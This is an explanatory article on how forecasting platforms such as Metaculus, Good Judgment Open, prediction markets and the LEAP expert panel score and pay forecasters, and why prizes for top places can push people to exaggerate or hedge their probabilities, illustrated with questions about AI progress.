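# Incentives on Forecasting Platforms and Their Effect on Forecasts About AI

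## How is a probability forecast scored, and what else does a forecaster gain from it?

A forecasting platform is a website where people estimate the probability that something will happen, or the date by which it might. The platform combines their estimates into one forecast, publishes it, and scores everyone who took part once the outcome is known. Metaculus does this for thousands of forecasters, on questions that may take weeks or decades to settle, and Good Judgment Open works similarly. On other sites, such as Manifold and PredictIt, people trade contracts on events, and the price of a contract serves as the probability. The forecasts are also used outside these sites. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, mention their use for the risk of nuclear war, the course of the coronavirus pandemic and the rate of AI progress.

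Forecasters may get points, money, a title or just enjoyment from forecasting. Whether these rewards give them a reason to enter the probability they really believe depends first on how the platform scores them.

### One question, from wording to answer

A good forecasting question has an outcome that leaves little room for dispute. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which runs a yearly forecasting contest with Metaculus, asked readers for questions with objective outcomes only in *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*. Readers could suggest asking whether Congress's approval rating will be above 40% on 1 December, but not whether Congress will do a good job.

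Two Metaculus users, clearthis and Caracoa, wrote a question asking whether an AI system would solve any of the six unsolved Millennium Prize Problems before July 2025. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous mathematics problems, and Grigori Perelman had solved one. By November 2024, 73 people had entered a probability. Their mean was 2.8% and their median 1%. The mean was higher because a few people entered much higher probabilities, which raise a mean but hardly move a median.

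The 1% is the crowd forecast, the combined forecast of everyone on the question. Metaculus calls its version the Community Prediction and computes it as a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. By January 2025, Metaculus had 75 forecasters on the question and a crowd forecast of 0.8%. All six problems were still open in July, so the answer was No. A question's resolution is its official settling, by criteria that its author wrote in advance.

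The resolution would have been harder fourteen months later, in September 2026, when AI solved one of the six problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the result came from OpenAI and concerned the Navier-Stokes equations for the motion of fluids, whose solutions can in some cases "blow up". According to MathWorld, the Clay Institute called the problem "apparently" settled three days later, but awarded no prize and kept the problem's status as "Active". The contracts in Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* pay only once the institute officially announces an award, and only for a positive proof unless a contract specifically allows counterexamples, so a trader who was right about the mathematics could still lose money.

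Even careful criteria leave some decisions to a judge. Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2028?* concerns hundreds of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Any fully automated method counts, and a credible blog post is enough evidence. The question's creator later added that a system may use any amount of computing power, and kept discretion over which results are valid.

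A forecast's horizon is the time between making the forecast and learning the answer. For the July 2025 question, the horizon was months. The user isinlor opened *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* on Metaculus in August 2020, and it is scheduled to resolve at the end of 2034. Someone who forecast on the first day might wait fourteen years for a score.

### The Brier score and the log score

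The obvious scoring rule, which gives each forecaster the probability they put on whatever happened, rewards exaggeration. Someone who said 80% gets 0.8 if the event occurs and 0.2 if it does not. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates the problem with a die. The chance of rolling a six is about 17%, but a forecaster who reports 17% averages 0.72, while one who reports 5% averages 0.80.

A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) calls a rule strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score, given the forecaster's beliefs. There are infinitely many such rules, but two matter most in practice.

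The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Let p be the report, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − x)²

Lower is better. On the July 2025 question, a forecast of 1% earned 0.0001 and a forecast of 50% earned 0.25. To see that the score is proper, suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p. With probability q the score will be (1 − p)², and otherwise it will be p². The expected score is therefore

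q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2qp + p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first term, (p − q)². It is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the honest report is the single best one.

The incentive to report honestly is also weak when a forecast is close to the true probability. Shading a forecast by five percentage points worsens the expected score by 0.05², or 0.0025, which is tiny compared with the effect of luck on any one question. The forecaster cannot control the second term, q(1 − q), which is the expected score of a perfectly honest and well-informed forecast. It rises to 0.25 for an event as uncertain as a coin toss, so a bad Brier score may only mean that the question was hard.

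A forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better, depends partly on how hard the questions are. Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* reports that the blog's author placed 17th out of 378 with a score of 0.23 in the last quarter of 2024, and 39th out of 2,983 with a score of 0.12 in another contest with easier questions. So it makes sense to compare people only on the same questions. Metaculus does this with its peer score, which measures a forecast against all the others on a question. The crowd is hard to beat in such comparisons. On the 32 yes-or-no questions of the 2025 contest, it scored 0.17 against the blogger's 0.21, and the blogger was closer to the truth on only 13.

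The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

Log score = ln(p) if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not

Higher scores are better, and the best possible score is 0. This rule is proper too, because the expected score, q ln(p) + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is highest when q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which means p = q. In the die example, an honest report of 17% averages −0.45, compared with −0.54 for a report of 5%.

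The two rules differ most for probabilities near 0% or 100%. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but the log score has no lower limit. For a forecaster on the July 2025 question, moving from 1% to 0.1% raised the log score by 0.009 when the answer turned out to be No. The same move would have lowered it by 2.3 if the answer had been Yes. Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, which keeps the losses finite.

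Log scores on yes-or-no questions are never above zero, which users found confusing, so Metaculus also rescales them. On a yes-or-no question, its Baseline score is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to what happened, so a forecast of 50% scores 0 and a correct forecast of 100% scores +100. Metaculus uses this score in a worked example, in which a forecaster thinks a question has an 80% chance of resolving Yes and wonders what to enter. The last column adds the expected Brier score from the formula above.

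| Report | Baseline score if Yes | Baseline score if No | Expected Baseline score | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +48 | −74 | +24 | 0.170 |
| 80% | +68 | −132 | +28 | 0.160 |
| 90% | +85 | −232 | +21 | 0.170 |
| 99% | +99 | −564 | −34 | 0.196 |

For the honest report of 80%, the expected score is 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132, or about +28. Reporting 90% lowers it to +21, and reporting 99% lowers it to −34. But 99% has the highest score in the Yes column, and the forecaster believes there is an 80% chance that the event will happen. Exaggerating therefore usually earns a better score on a single question, even though it lowers the forecaster's average over many questions.

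### From weather forecasts to tournaments

Witkowski and colleagues recount that meteorologists developed proper scoring rules in the 1950s to encourage honest forecasts and to compare forecasters. Glenn Brier published his score in 1950. Weather suits the method well because a forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day learns the outcome by the next morning and has hundreds of scored forecasts within a year.

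Much later, from 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a tournament in which research teams forecast geopolitical events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won with forecasts from thousands of volunteers. Tetlock concluded from the result that such forecasts "should be on the desks of decision makers, including the president", in a passage that Sempere and Lawsen quote from his 2015 book with Dan Gardner.

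The project gave its top 2% of forecasters the title of superforecaster and paid for their travel to a superforecaster conference. Its volunteers were therefore scored with a proper rule but also competed for a title, and these two incentives do not encourage quite the same behaviour. Good Judgment has since drawn new superforecasters from the top 2% on its public site, Good Judgment Open. Sempere and Lawsen proved in 2021 that the site's scoring rule was itself not proper.

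### Score and reward

A score is the number a formula produces, while a reward is whatever the forecaster wants, such as money, rank, paid work, influence or enjoyment. Sempere and Lawsen describe a chain that can break at any link: society wants accurate probabilities, the platform picks a formula as a proxy for accuracy, and forecasters pursue their own rewards. The proof above shows only that honesty gives the best expected score, so it doesn't cover forecasters who want something other than a good score.

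The two coincide when the reward rises in a straight line with a proper score. Suppose a platform pays a dollars for taking part plus b dollars for every point. The expected payment is then a + b × (expected score), and whatever report is best for the score is best for the wallet. If the line bends, that guarantee is gone. (Some curves happen to keep it. The Brier score is itself a curved function of the log score.)

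A prize for passing a cut-off can reward exaggeration even when the scoring rule is proper. Suppose a platform pays $100 for any Baseline score above +80, and the forecaster from the table believes an event has an 80% chance of happening. An honest report scores +68 at most, so it never wins the money. A report of 90% scores +85 if the event happens, so by the forecaster's own estimate it wins $80 on average. Titles and qualifying ranks also depend on passing a cut-off, though the gain from exaggerating is harder to work out over many questions.

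Averaging scores can also distort which questions people choose to answer. Someone who wants to keep an average Brier score of 0.16 low should skip every question whose true probability q lies between 20% and 80%, even if they know q exactly, because their expected score on it, q(1 − q), is above 0.16. Sempere and Lawsen prove the general case. The platform then gets no forecasts from that person on its most uncertain questions, even if every forecast they do make is honest.

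Even when payment is proportional to score, a forecaster's satisfaction may not be proportional to the money. At a dollar a point, a forecaster who believes 80% and reports it risks losing $132. Reporting 70% instead reduces the possible loss to $74 and lowers expected winnings by only about $4, so a cautious person might well choose it. Theorists propose paying in lottery tickets for one fixed prize, because everyone prefers a higher chance of winning it, however they feel about risk.

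Witkowski and colleagues observe that forecasters are rarely paid by proper score outside experimental labs, and that most real forecasting takes place in competitions where only the highest-ranked win prizes. They say this is for practical reasons, because one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is cheaper to administer. But a forecaster can often improve their odds of coming first by reporting a more extreme probability than they believe.

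The most common reward is points and a place in a public ranking, which cost the platform almost nothing. Some tournaments divide a fixed prize pool among their forecasters by a published rule. For example, Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* divided $10,000 according to the forecasts standing on 17 January. On a prediction market, the reward is trading profit. If a contract pays a dollar when an event happens, a person who buys it at 78 cents makes 22 cents if the event happens and loses the 78 cents if it does not. Forecasters can also gain a reputation, including titles such as superforecaster, and this can lead to work. Metaculus has run a contest with the investment firm Bridgewater Associates that offered $25,000 in prizes and possible openings at the firm. Finally, clients and platforms pay fees to forecasters they hire for their record. A flat fee is the same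 whatever the forecaster reports, though the reports may affect whether the forecaster gets another contract.

Enjoyment can encourage honest effort. A forecaster can collect points on Metaculus by copying the crowd's forecast on every question, but Sempere and Lawsen doubt that anyone would enjoy this for long. The desire for influence is harder to reconcile with a scoring rule. Someone who wants governments to prepare for powerful AI, or to stop worrying about it, can use a high or low published probability today, while the forecast may not be scored for ten years.

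## How do the main platforms reward their forecasters?

Metaculus usually rewards forecasters with a score, a place on a leaderboard and sometimes a medal. Only a few win money. Good Judgment pays people with strong records to make forecasts, which it sells. Prediction markets let people trade for profit. Some research panels pay everyone who completes a survey, regardless of how accurate their forecasts are.

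### Scores and medals on Metaculus

Until late 2023, Metaculus ranked its users by points, which measured them against both a fixed baseline and other forecasters. It then replaced the points with a separate score for each comparison. The Baseline leaderboard suits people who forecast on many questions, while the Peer leaderboard suits people who research a few questions deeply.

The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance, which means 50% on a yes-or-no question and 1/N on a question with N possible answers. If p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, then

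Baseline score = 100 × (1 + ln p / ln N)

With two answers, this formula is the same as the yes-or-no formula given earlier. A forecaster who gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1%, the lowest allowed, scores −897 on a yes-or-no question and −232 on a question with eight answers. On questions about a number or a date, such as the year in which AI will reach some milestone, forecasters spread their probability over a range, and scores run from −230 to +183. The worst possible forecast of an AI date therefore loses about a quarter as many points as the worst possible yes-or-no forecast.

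The Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and the log scores of everyone else on the question, multiplied by 100:

Peer score = 100 × (own log score − average log score of the others)

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe put 90%, 60% and 30% on an event, and it happens. Ana's log score is ln 0.9, or −0.105. Ben's and Chloe's log scores average −0.857, so Ana's Peer score is 100 × (−0.105 + 0.857), or about +75.

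| Forecaster | Forecast | Log score if Yes | Peer score if Yes | Log score if No | Peer score if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | −0.105 | +75.2 | −2.303 | −166.6 |
| Ben | 60% | −0.511 | +14.4 | −0.916 | +41.3 |
| Chloe | 30% | −1.204 | −89.6 | −0.357 | +125.3 |
| Sum | | | 0 | | 0 |

Peer scores sum to zero, because whatever Ana gains in the comparison with Ben, Ben loses. Ana's best report is still her honest one, because the log scores subtracted from hers don't depend on what she reports (unless the others react to her forecast). But someone who expects to do worse than the others has a reason not to forecast, because people who don't forecast score zero.

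Ben gains whichever way the question resolves. The log score penalizes a bad miss so heavily that a middle forecast can beat the average score of the two on either side. Metaculus's crowd forecast, a median, also has a positive Peer score on average. Metaculus says this is because the median is less noisy and less biased than most of the individual forecasts behind it, and updates more often.

Metaculus awards medals by rank. According to its *Medals FAQ*, the top 1% of forecasters get gold, the next 1% silver and the next 3% bronze, out of everyone who made at least one forecast in the period. For the Baseline medals, Metaculus adds up a person's scores, so forecasting more helps. For the Peer medals, it divides the sum of a person's scores by their total coverage, which is the sum of the shares of each question's lifetime during which they had a forecast standing. It treats any total coverage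 below 30 as 30, which makes it hard to win a medal by luck. For example, a newcomer who scores +90 on one question with full coverage gets 90/30, or 3, rather than 90.

On Metaculus, questions about the distant future can take many years to count towards an accuracy medal. Each medal covers a period of one, two, five, ten or more calendar years, and a question counts only towards the shortest period that contains it. The question of whether AI will solve the next Millennium Prize Problem opened in 2020 and closes at the end of 2034, so it doesn't fit into even a ten-year period. If a question resolves early, Metaculus still keeps it in its original period, because otherwise forecasters who had expected the event early would look better than they deserved until the remaining questions resolved.

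Metaculus also gives annual medals for writing questions, based on how many people forecast on each question that year. It scores authors with an h-index, a measure that universities apply to researchers' publications. An author scores 20 by having 20 questions with at least 200 forecasters each, so someone who wrote 20 popular long-range questions in 2016 could score 20 every year afterwards without writing another. Comments earn medals in a similar way, based on their upvotes. A user can therefore earn a medal this year for asking when AI will reach a distant milestone, or for arguing about it in the comments, while a forecaster has to wait until the question resolves to be rewarded for giving the right date.

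### Prize money on Metaculus

Since March 2024, Metaculus has divided tournament prize pools by a formula built on Peer scores. Let S be the sum of a forecaster's Peer scores over all the questions in the tournament, counting zero for any question they skipped. If S is positive, the forecaster receives

Prize = pool × S² / (sum of S² over everyone whose S is positive)

A forecaster whose S is negative gets nothing and owes nothing. Suppose four people compete for $5,000 and finish with sums of 300, 200, 100 and −600. The squares of the positive sums are 90,000, 40,000 and 10,000, so the prizes are $3,214, $1,429 and $357. First place gets nine times as much money as third place for three times the score.

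The same effect appears in a past tournament for AI forecasting systems, or bots. Metaculus's leaderboard lists a prize of $4,477 for the winner, which scored 3,833 points, and $1,326 for the tenth-placed bot, which scored 2,087. The winner's score was 1.8 times as high as the tenth-placed bot's, and its prize was 3.4 times as large.

Metaculus squares forecasters' scores to encourage them to forecast on every question and to start early. It describes the method as essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions, though a short contest on closely related AI questions might not meet that condition. The older formula raised e to the power of the forecaster's score and multiplied the result by their coverage.

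Metaculus pays no prize below $50 in tournaments that end after 1 June 2025, so many forecasters with a positive score win nothing. The leftover money goes to people with higher scores. Metaculus says this policy limits administrative costs.

The Metaculus Cup is the regular contest for people, with three seasons a year. The fall 2026 season runs from 28 August to 1 January with a prize pool of $5,000. Metaculus will add $2,500 if the crowd forecast beats a guest forecaster, the data journalist Kiko Llaneras. This unusual incentive gives competitors a shared reason to make the crowd accurate, while the rest of the pool rewards them for beating each other. When Metaculus launched the series, it also set aside part of the pool for the ten best comments. A comment with strong reasoning could win even if it pointed in the wrong direction.

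The 2026 Astral Codex Ten contest has a $10,000 pool, twice the Cup's, but it pays for only one set of forecasts. People can update their forecasts after 17 January, but according to Astral Codex Ten, the updates count only towards the site's leaderboards. The previous year's contest drew more than 4,500 forecasters on 33 questions, Astral Codex Ten reports. If as many entered in 2026, the pool would average about $2 per person, and because the minimum prize is $50, at most 200 people could win one. Writing a question offered much better odds of a large prize. Ten readers shared $3,000 for their suggestions, with $700 going to the best.

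The largest prize pools go to bots. Metaculus runs a $50,000 bot tournament of 300 to 500 questions alongside each season of the Cup. In other contests, bots take places on the leaderboard but can win prizes only if the contest's rules allow it. People may use AI to help them forecast. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a bot called laertes led the summer Cup with 661 points, ahead of the best human with 621, and bots held five of the top ten places.

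Anyone aged 13 or over can enter most Metaculus contests for free. Metaculus pays prizes after a contest or one of its stages ends. It cannot send money to people in countries under US sanctions, but they can still win medals. If Metaculus corrects the answer to a question after announcing the winners, it normally leaves the prizes unchanged.

Metaculus hides the crowd forecast at the start of many tournament questions to discourage copying. In some tournaments, forecasts made while it is hidden count for half or all of a person's coverage.

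A few forecasters get paid work through Metaculus. It hires out a team of Pro Forecasters to clients, and gives respiratory disease forecasts for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as an example. The Federation of American Scientists' *(Mathematically) Predicting the Future with Professional Forecaster Philipp Schoenegger* reported that Metaculus had recruited about two dozen Pros from the best forecasters in its community. The Pros' pay rates do not appear to be public.

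### Good Judgment and its superforecasters

On Good Judgment Open, the main reward is a ranking by relative Brier score. For each day a person has a forecast on a question, the site subtracts the crowd's median Brier score from theirs. It averages these differences and multiplies the result by the share of days on which the person had a forecast. A negative score means the person did better than the crowd. The site adds the squared errors for Yes and No, so its Brier scores run from 0 to 2, double those from the simpler formula that counts only the error for Yes. It also groups questions into themed contests called challenges, which have their own leaderboards and often an outside sponsor.

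A high rank can lead to the title of superforecaster and a place in the pool kept by Good Judgment Inc., the company that runs the site. But Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most superforecasters came through the US intelligence tournament, so they earned the title more than ten years ago, mainly on geopolitical questions.

According to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), forecasters in that tournament received $150 for meeting a minimum level of participation, regardless of accuracy, and the reward for accuracy was status, through leaderboards that showed the Brier scores of the top 20. The best-known evidence of forecasting skill therefore comes from people who competed for a rank and a title.

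Good Judgment now pays superforecasters to forecast for its clients. Its *Forecasting Services* offers subscriptions to forecasts on questions of broad interest, and custom forecasts for single organisations. Its pay rates for forecasters do not appear to be public. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that hiring a team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. One research panel on AI publishes its rate for superforecasters, which is $83.33 per survey.

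Entry to the pool is the valuable prize for an ambitious newcomer to Good Judgment Open, so a slightly better score matters most to someone just below the cut-off.

### The policy platform that became RAND's

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, started a forecasting site called Foretell to inform US policy on technology. The site later moved to the University of Maryland under the name INFER, and in February 2024 it became the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024). Several thousand people made forecasts on the site. The initiative has ended, and its website is now a read-only archive.

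Anyone could compete for a place on the leaderboards, which ranked people by relative Brier score. These rankings could be noisy. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Iran* leaderboard, the person in first place had forecast on one question and scored −0.90, ahead of someone who scored −0.82 over ten questions. Metaculus prevents this on its Peer leaderboard by using a minimum of 30 for total coverage.

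Foretell also paid a selected group of forecasters. In *Foretell's Pro Forecasters Gear Up for Season 02*, Pineda (2021) announced the first 50, who would receive training and a monthly payment. Most had taken part extensively and scored well on at least ten questions in the first season. A few places went to people who ranked highly on other sites.

By 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RFI) paid its Pro Forecasters $200 a month for 8 to 10 hours of work, or $20 to $25 an hour. It asked them to make or update forecasts every week or two, give written reasons, and attend to questions that few others were answering (*RFI Pro Forecaster Program*). Those who met these commitments were paid quarterly, and the amount did not depend on their accuracy that month. Accuracy did matter for admission, because RFI invited applications from people who had ranked in the top 50 on a site such as Metaculus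 or Good Judgment Open (*Apply to be an RFI Pro Forecaster*). A ranking that paid nothing on one site could therefore lead to $2,400 a year on another. RFI also accepted subject experts who had never forecast before.

This arrangement avoids people skipping hard questions to protect their averages, because the platform could direct paid forecasters to the questions that needed them. The paid group also consistently beat the crowd in 2024, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview*. But the platform had picked most of them for their accuracy and asked them to update often, so the comparison does not show that the $200 made anyone more accurate.

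### Play money and real money

On Manifold, people trade with play money called mana, and the main reward is a larger balance and the standing that comes with it. A new user could start with 1,000 mana, according to a 2025 copy of the market *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* Rewards in that market could also depend on its creator's judgment. If no clear result emerged by the end of 2025, the creator planned to resolve the question to their own probability that an existing AI system could out-forecast the community, so traders would gain mana by predicting one person's opinion. The creator promised not to trade in the market.

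Kalshi is a US exchange where people trade contracts on events for dollars. The founder of an AI forecasting start-up told Alexander that the company's system had turned $35 into $2 million there in seven months (*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, 2026). Polymarket offers similar contracts, which traders buy with a digital currency tied to the dollar.

### Panels that pay for taking part

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. About once a month it asks panellists five or six questions about AI, such as how much electricity AI will use in 2030. Over the first three surveys, 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public.

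Each group receives a different fee:

| Group | People | Fee per survey | Median time per survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 339 | $166.67 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 60 | $83.33 | 90 minutes |
| Public | about 1,400 | $8 | 29 minutes |

Experts get twice the superforecasters' fee for about half the time, so they earn roughly four times as much per hour. The higher pay is presumably needed to interest busy and prominent people, since it is the superforecasters who have proven records of accuracy. The true hourly rates for both groups are lower than the recorded times suggest, because the timer stops whenever someone leaves the survey to look something up.

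The panel costs far more than a forecasting contest. An expert who completes all twelve surveys in a year earns $2,000, so fees would total $678,000 if all 339 experts did. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, recommended $1,071,000 over two years to support the panel. Three seasons of the Metaculus Cup cost $15,000 a year at the current prize pool.

Even at these rates, some kinds of expert were more willing to join than others. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of the leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. Reweighting the answers to correct for these gaps made little difference to the overall results.

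A fee for finishing a survey gives people no reason to think hard about their answers. LEAP therefore adds prizes for accuracy, using proper scoring rules. It uses the Brier score for probabilities. For quantities, it asks for a median and for the 25th and 75th percentiles, and it scores these by a rule that penalises errors in one direction more than the other. If q is the forecaster's 25th percentile and x is the true value, then

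Penalty = 0.25 × (x − q) if x is above q, and 0.75 × (q − x) if x is below q

One LEAP question asks what share of US work hours will involve help from generative AI in 2030, and 9% was a typical answer for the 25th percentile. If the true figure is 12%, the penalty for that answer is 0.25 × 3, or 0.75. If it is 6%, the penalty is 0.75 × 3, or 2.25. Raising the estimate by a point adds 0.75 to the penalty if the true value is lower and reduces it by 0.25 if the true value is higher. The expected increase and reduction are equal when there is a 25% chance that the true value is lower (0.25 × 0.75 = 0.75 × 0.25). Forecasters therefore minimize their expected penalty by reporting their real 25th percentile.

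Murphy and colleagues also designed the prizes so that answering an extra question never reduces a person's chance of winning. On Metaculus, an extra answer can reduce that chance, because a bad Peer score lowers the person's total. LEAP adjusts scores for the difficulty of each question, but as of November 2025 the researchers had not yet published full details of the adjustments.

The institute also awards prizes for the best written reasoning. Human and AI judges choose the winners after each survey, and the institute keeps the criteria secret so that forecasters can't tailor their reasoning to them. Forecasters can receive these prizes soon after the survey, even when their forecasts are about 2040.

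The Social Science Prediction Platform, where researchers collect forecasts of study results, also combines a fee with a bonus. According to the platform's *About the Forecasting Panel*, members receive $200 for each six months in which they complete at least 80% of the surveys. After a year, those in the top accuracy tier get another $300.

### The arrangements compared

The cash payments that reach forecasters soonest usually depend least on accuracy. LEAP pays for each survey and RAND paid for each month of work, while platforms can't award prizes for accuracy until the answers are known. The Metaculus Cup pays within months because its questions resolve that quickly. Markets are a partial exception, since a trader can sell a contract at a profit long before the event, but that profit depends on what other traders come to believe.

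| Platform | What it rewards | Who may join | Money at stake | When it pays | Can people see others' forecasts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus leaderboards | Baseline and Peer scores, comments, question writing | Anyone | None | Medals after periods of one to ten years or more | Yes, mostly |
| Metaculus Cup, fall 2026 | Squared sum of Peer scores | Anyone 13 or over; bots cannot win by default | $5,000, plus a possible $2,500 | After the season ends | Often not at first |
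| Astral Codex Ten contest, 2026 | Accuracy of forecasts standing on 17 January | Anyone 13 or over; bots welcome | $10,000 | After the contest ends | Often not at first |
| Good Judgment Open | Relative Brier score | Anyone | Mainly a route to paid work | Rankings change as questions resolve | Yes |
| Good Judgment's client work | Forecasts for clients | Superforecasters | Rates apparently not public | Terms apparently not public | Yes, within the team |
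| RAND Forecasting Initiative (closed) | Rank for all; regular forecasting for the paid group | Anyone; paid group by selection | $200 a month | Quarterly | Yes |
| Manifold | Trading profit | Anyone | Play money | When a question resolves or the trader sells | Yes, through the price |
| Kalshi | Trading profit | Adults, where the law allows | The trader's own dollars | When a contract settles or the trader sells | Yes, through the price |
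| Polymarket | Trading profit | Adults, where the law allows | The trader's own digital dollars | When a contract settles or the trader sells | Yes, through the price |
| LEAP | Completed surveys, accuracy and written reasoning | By invitation | $8 to $166.67 per survey, plus prizes | Fees per survey; accuracy prizes once there is an answer to score | Only in later reports |

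## Do prizes for the top places make forecasters misreport?

A winner-take-all contest rewards only the top place or places, so forecasters who want the prize may have a better chance of winning if they report something other than what they believe. Witkowski and colleagues show this with two forecasters and one event. The first believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and the rival reports 90%. If the first forecaster reports 80%, they win only if the event doesn't happen, which by their own estimate is a 20% chance. If they report 91%, they win if the event happens, which raises their chance to 80%.

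This exaggeration worsens the forecaster's expected Brier score by only 0.11², or about 0.012, but makes them four times as likely to win. A rival who expects this has a reason to report an even higher probability, so both could end up reporting nearly 100% for an event that neither considers certain.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who want both a good score and to beat someone else. They showed that such forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than they believe. Their forecasts will look overconfident even if their private beliefs are well calibrated, meaning that events they consider 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. A reader who knows how much the forecasters exaggerate can correct for it.

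In some cases the best forecaster can't win by reporting honestly. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event whose true probability is 50%. Alice reports 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. Alice can win only by reporting something more extreme than one of them, such as 0% or 100%, which gives her a 50% chance of winning.

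On questions about a date, forecasters can improve their chance of winning by naming a date slightly different from everyone else's. Suppose three people think an event is equally likely to come at any time from the start of 2030 to the start of 2040, and the prize goes to whoever names the closest date. If they all name the midpoint, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. If one of them names a slightly earlier date instead, that person wins almost half the time, because they win whenever the event comes before that date. Naming the start of 2030 would win only a quarter of the time.

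### Do more questions solve the problem?

Most contests have more than one question, so a single gamble has less effect on the final ranking. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest of five questions with numerical answers. Thirty entrants made errors of various sizes, and a thirty-first knew the true probabilities. The table gives that entrant's chance of finishing in the top three.

| Strategy | Chance of a top-three place |
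|---|---|
| Honest forecasts on all five questions | 13.46% |
| One distorted forecast | 16.2% |
| Two distorted forecasts | 17.3% |

An entrant would finish in the top three by luck alone 3 times in 31, or 9.7% of the time, so perfect knowledge helped surprisingly little in such a short contest. The simulation ran each strategy 5,000 times, and the gain from distorting one forecast is too large to be due to chance. The further gain from distorting a second forecast is small and could be due to chance. Distorting one forecast helped much less once the contest had about ten questions.

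But ten questions may be too few in a bigger field. Sempere and Lawsen also simulated 100 entrants on 30 questions, with a prize for the top five. The entrant who knew the true probabilities reached the top five about 10% of the time, compared with about 15% for entrants whose forecasts were centred slightly off the truth, some of whom were unskilled. These entrants erred in different ways, so their forecasts were spread out and a few landed very close to the answers.

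In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, honest experts were less likely to reach the top five than any other group. The most successful entrants were experts who picked the question where their forecast was closest to 50% and changed that forecast to 0% or 100% at random. The simulation used the Brier score, and the same strategy would be much riskier with a log score.

### Why a strong favourite might hedge

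Forecasters can have a reason to misreport however many questions a contest has, as Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) proved in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. In their counterexample, the best forecaster does better by reporting forecasts that are more moderate than their beliefs. It is commonly assumed that forecasters become honest once there are enough questions, and Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, wrote that "in the long run it is best to be 'honest'".

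Suppose every event has either a 90% or a 10% chance of happening. One expert knows which, while the other entrants know nothing and always report 50%, which earns them a Brier score of 0.25. If the expert reports honestly and the less likely outcome happens in 30% of the events, their average score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which ties with the others. So they win if the less likely outcome happens in fewer than 30% of the events. If they report 70% and 30% instead, they win if it happens in fewer than 40%. Hedging worsens their expected score but makes them more likely to win. Monroe and colleagues compare this to a basketball team running down the clock when it is ahead late in a game.

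The expert gains very little from hedging in this example. With 40 events, they should expect about four surprises, and an honest expert fails to win outright only if there are at least twelve, which happens in fewer than one contest in 2,000. But an expert who cares only about winning still has a reason to hedge, and anyone who relies on their forecasts then sees 70% where the expert believes 90%.

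Monroe and colleagues also found conditions under which two forecasters will be roughly honest. Each must be quite uncertain how their scores will compare, and each must put their own chance of winning between about 20% and 80%. Within that range, each extra point of score adds about the same amount to the chance of winning, so trying to win is nearly the same as trying to score well. Extra questions bring two evenly matched forecasters closer to honesty. But if one is better, extra questions also make the result more predictable, and the conditions no longer hold.

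Real contests usually have several strong forecasters, and each has to beat whichever of the others does best, which gives even strong forecasters a reason to exaggerate. Monroe and colleagues suspect that the best forecaster will usually win anyway if there are enough questions. A contest could therefore be good at identifying talented forecasters even if the probabilities it collects are unreliable. The researchers suggest showing less information on leaderboards during a contest, because forecasters have most reason to misreport when they know they are far ahead or far behind.

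### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues proved that if a contest picks its winner without any randomness, honesty can't be strictly the best choice in every situation. In a contest on one event, with everyone else's forecasts fixed, a report either wins whatever happens, wins only if the event happens, wins only if it doesn't, or never wins. Since there are infinitely many probabilities to report and only four possible results, many different reports must have the same result. Against a rival at 90%, for example, reports of 70% and 80% both win only if the event doesn't happen, so someone who believes 80% has no reason to report it rather than 70%. More events allow more combinations of wins and losses, but still a finite number, so the same argument applies.

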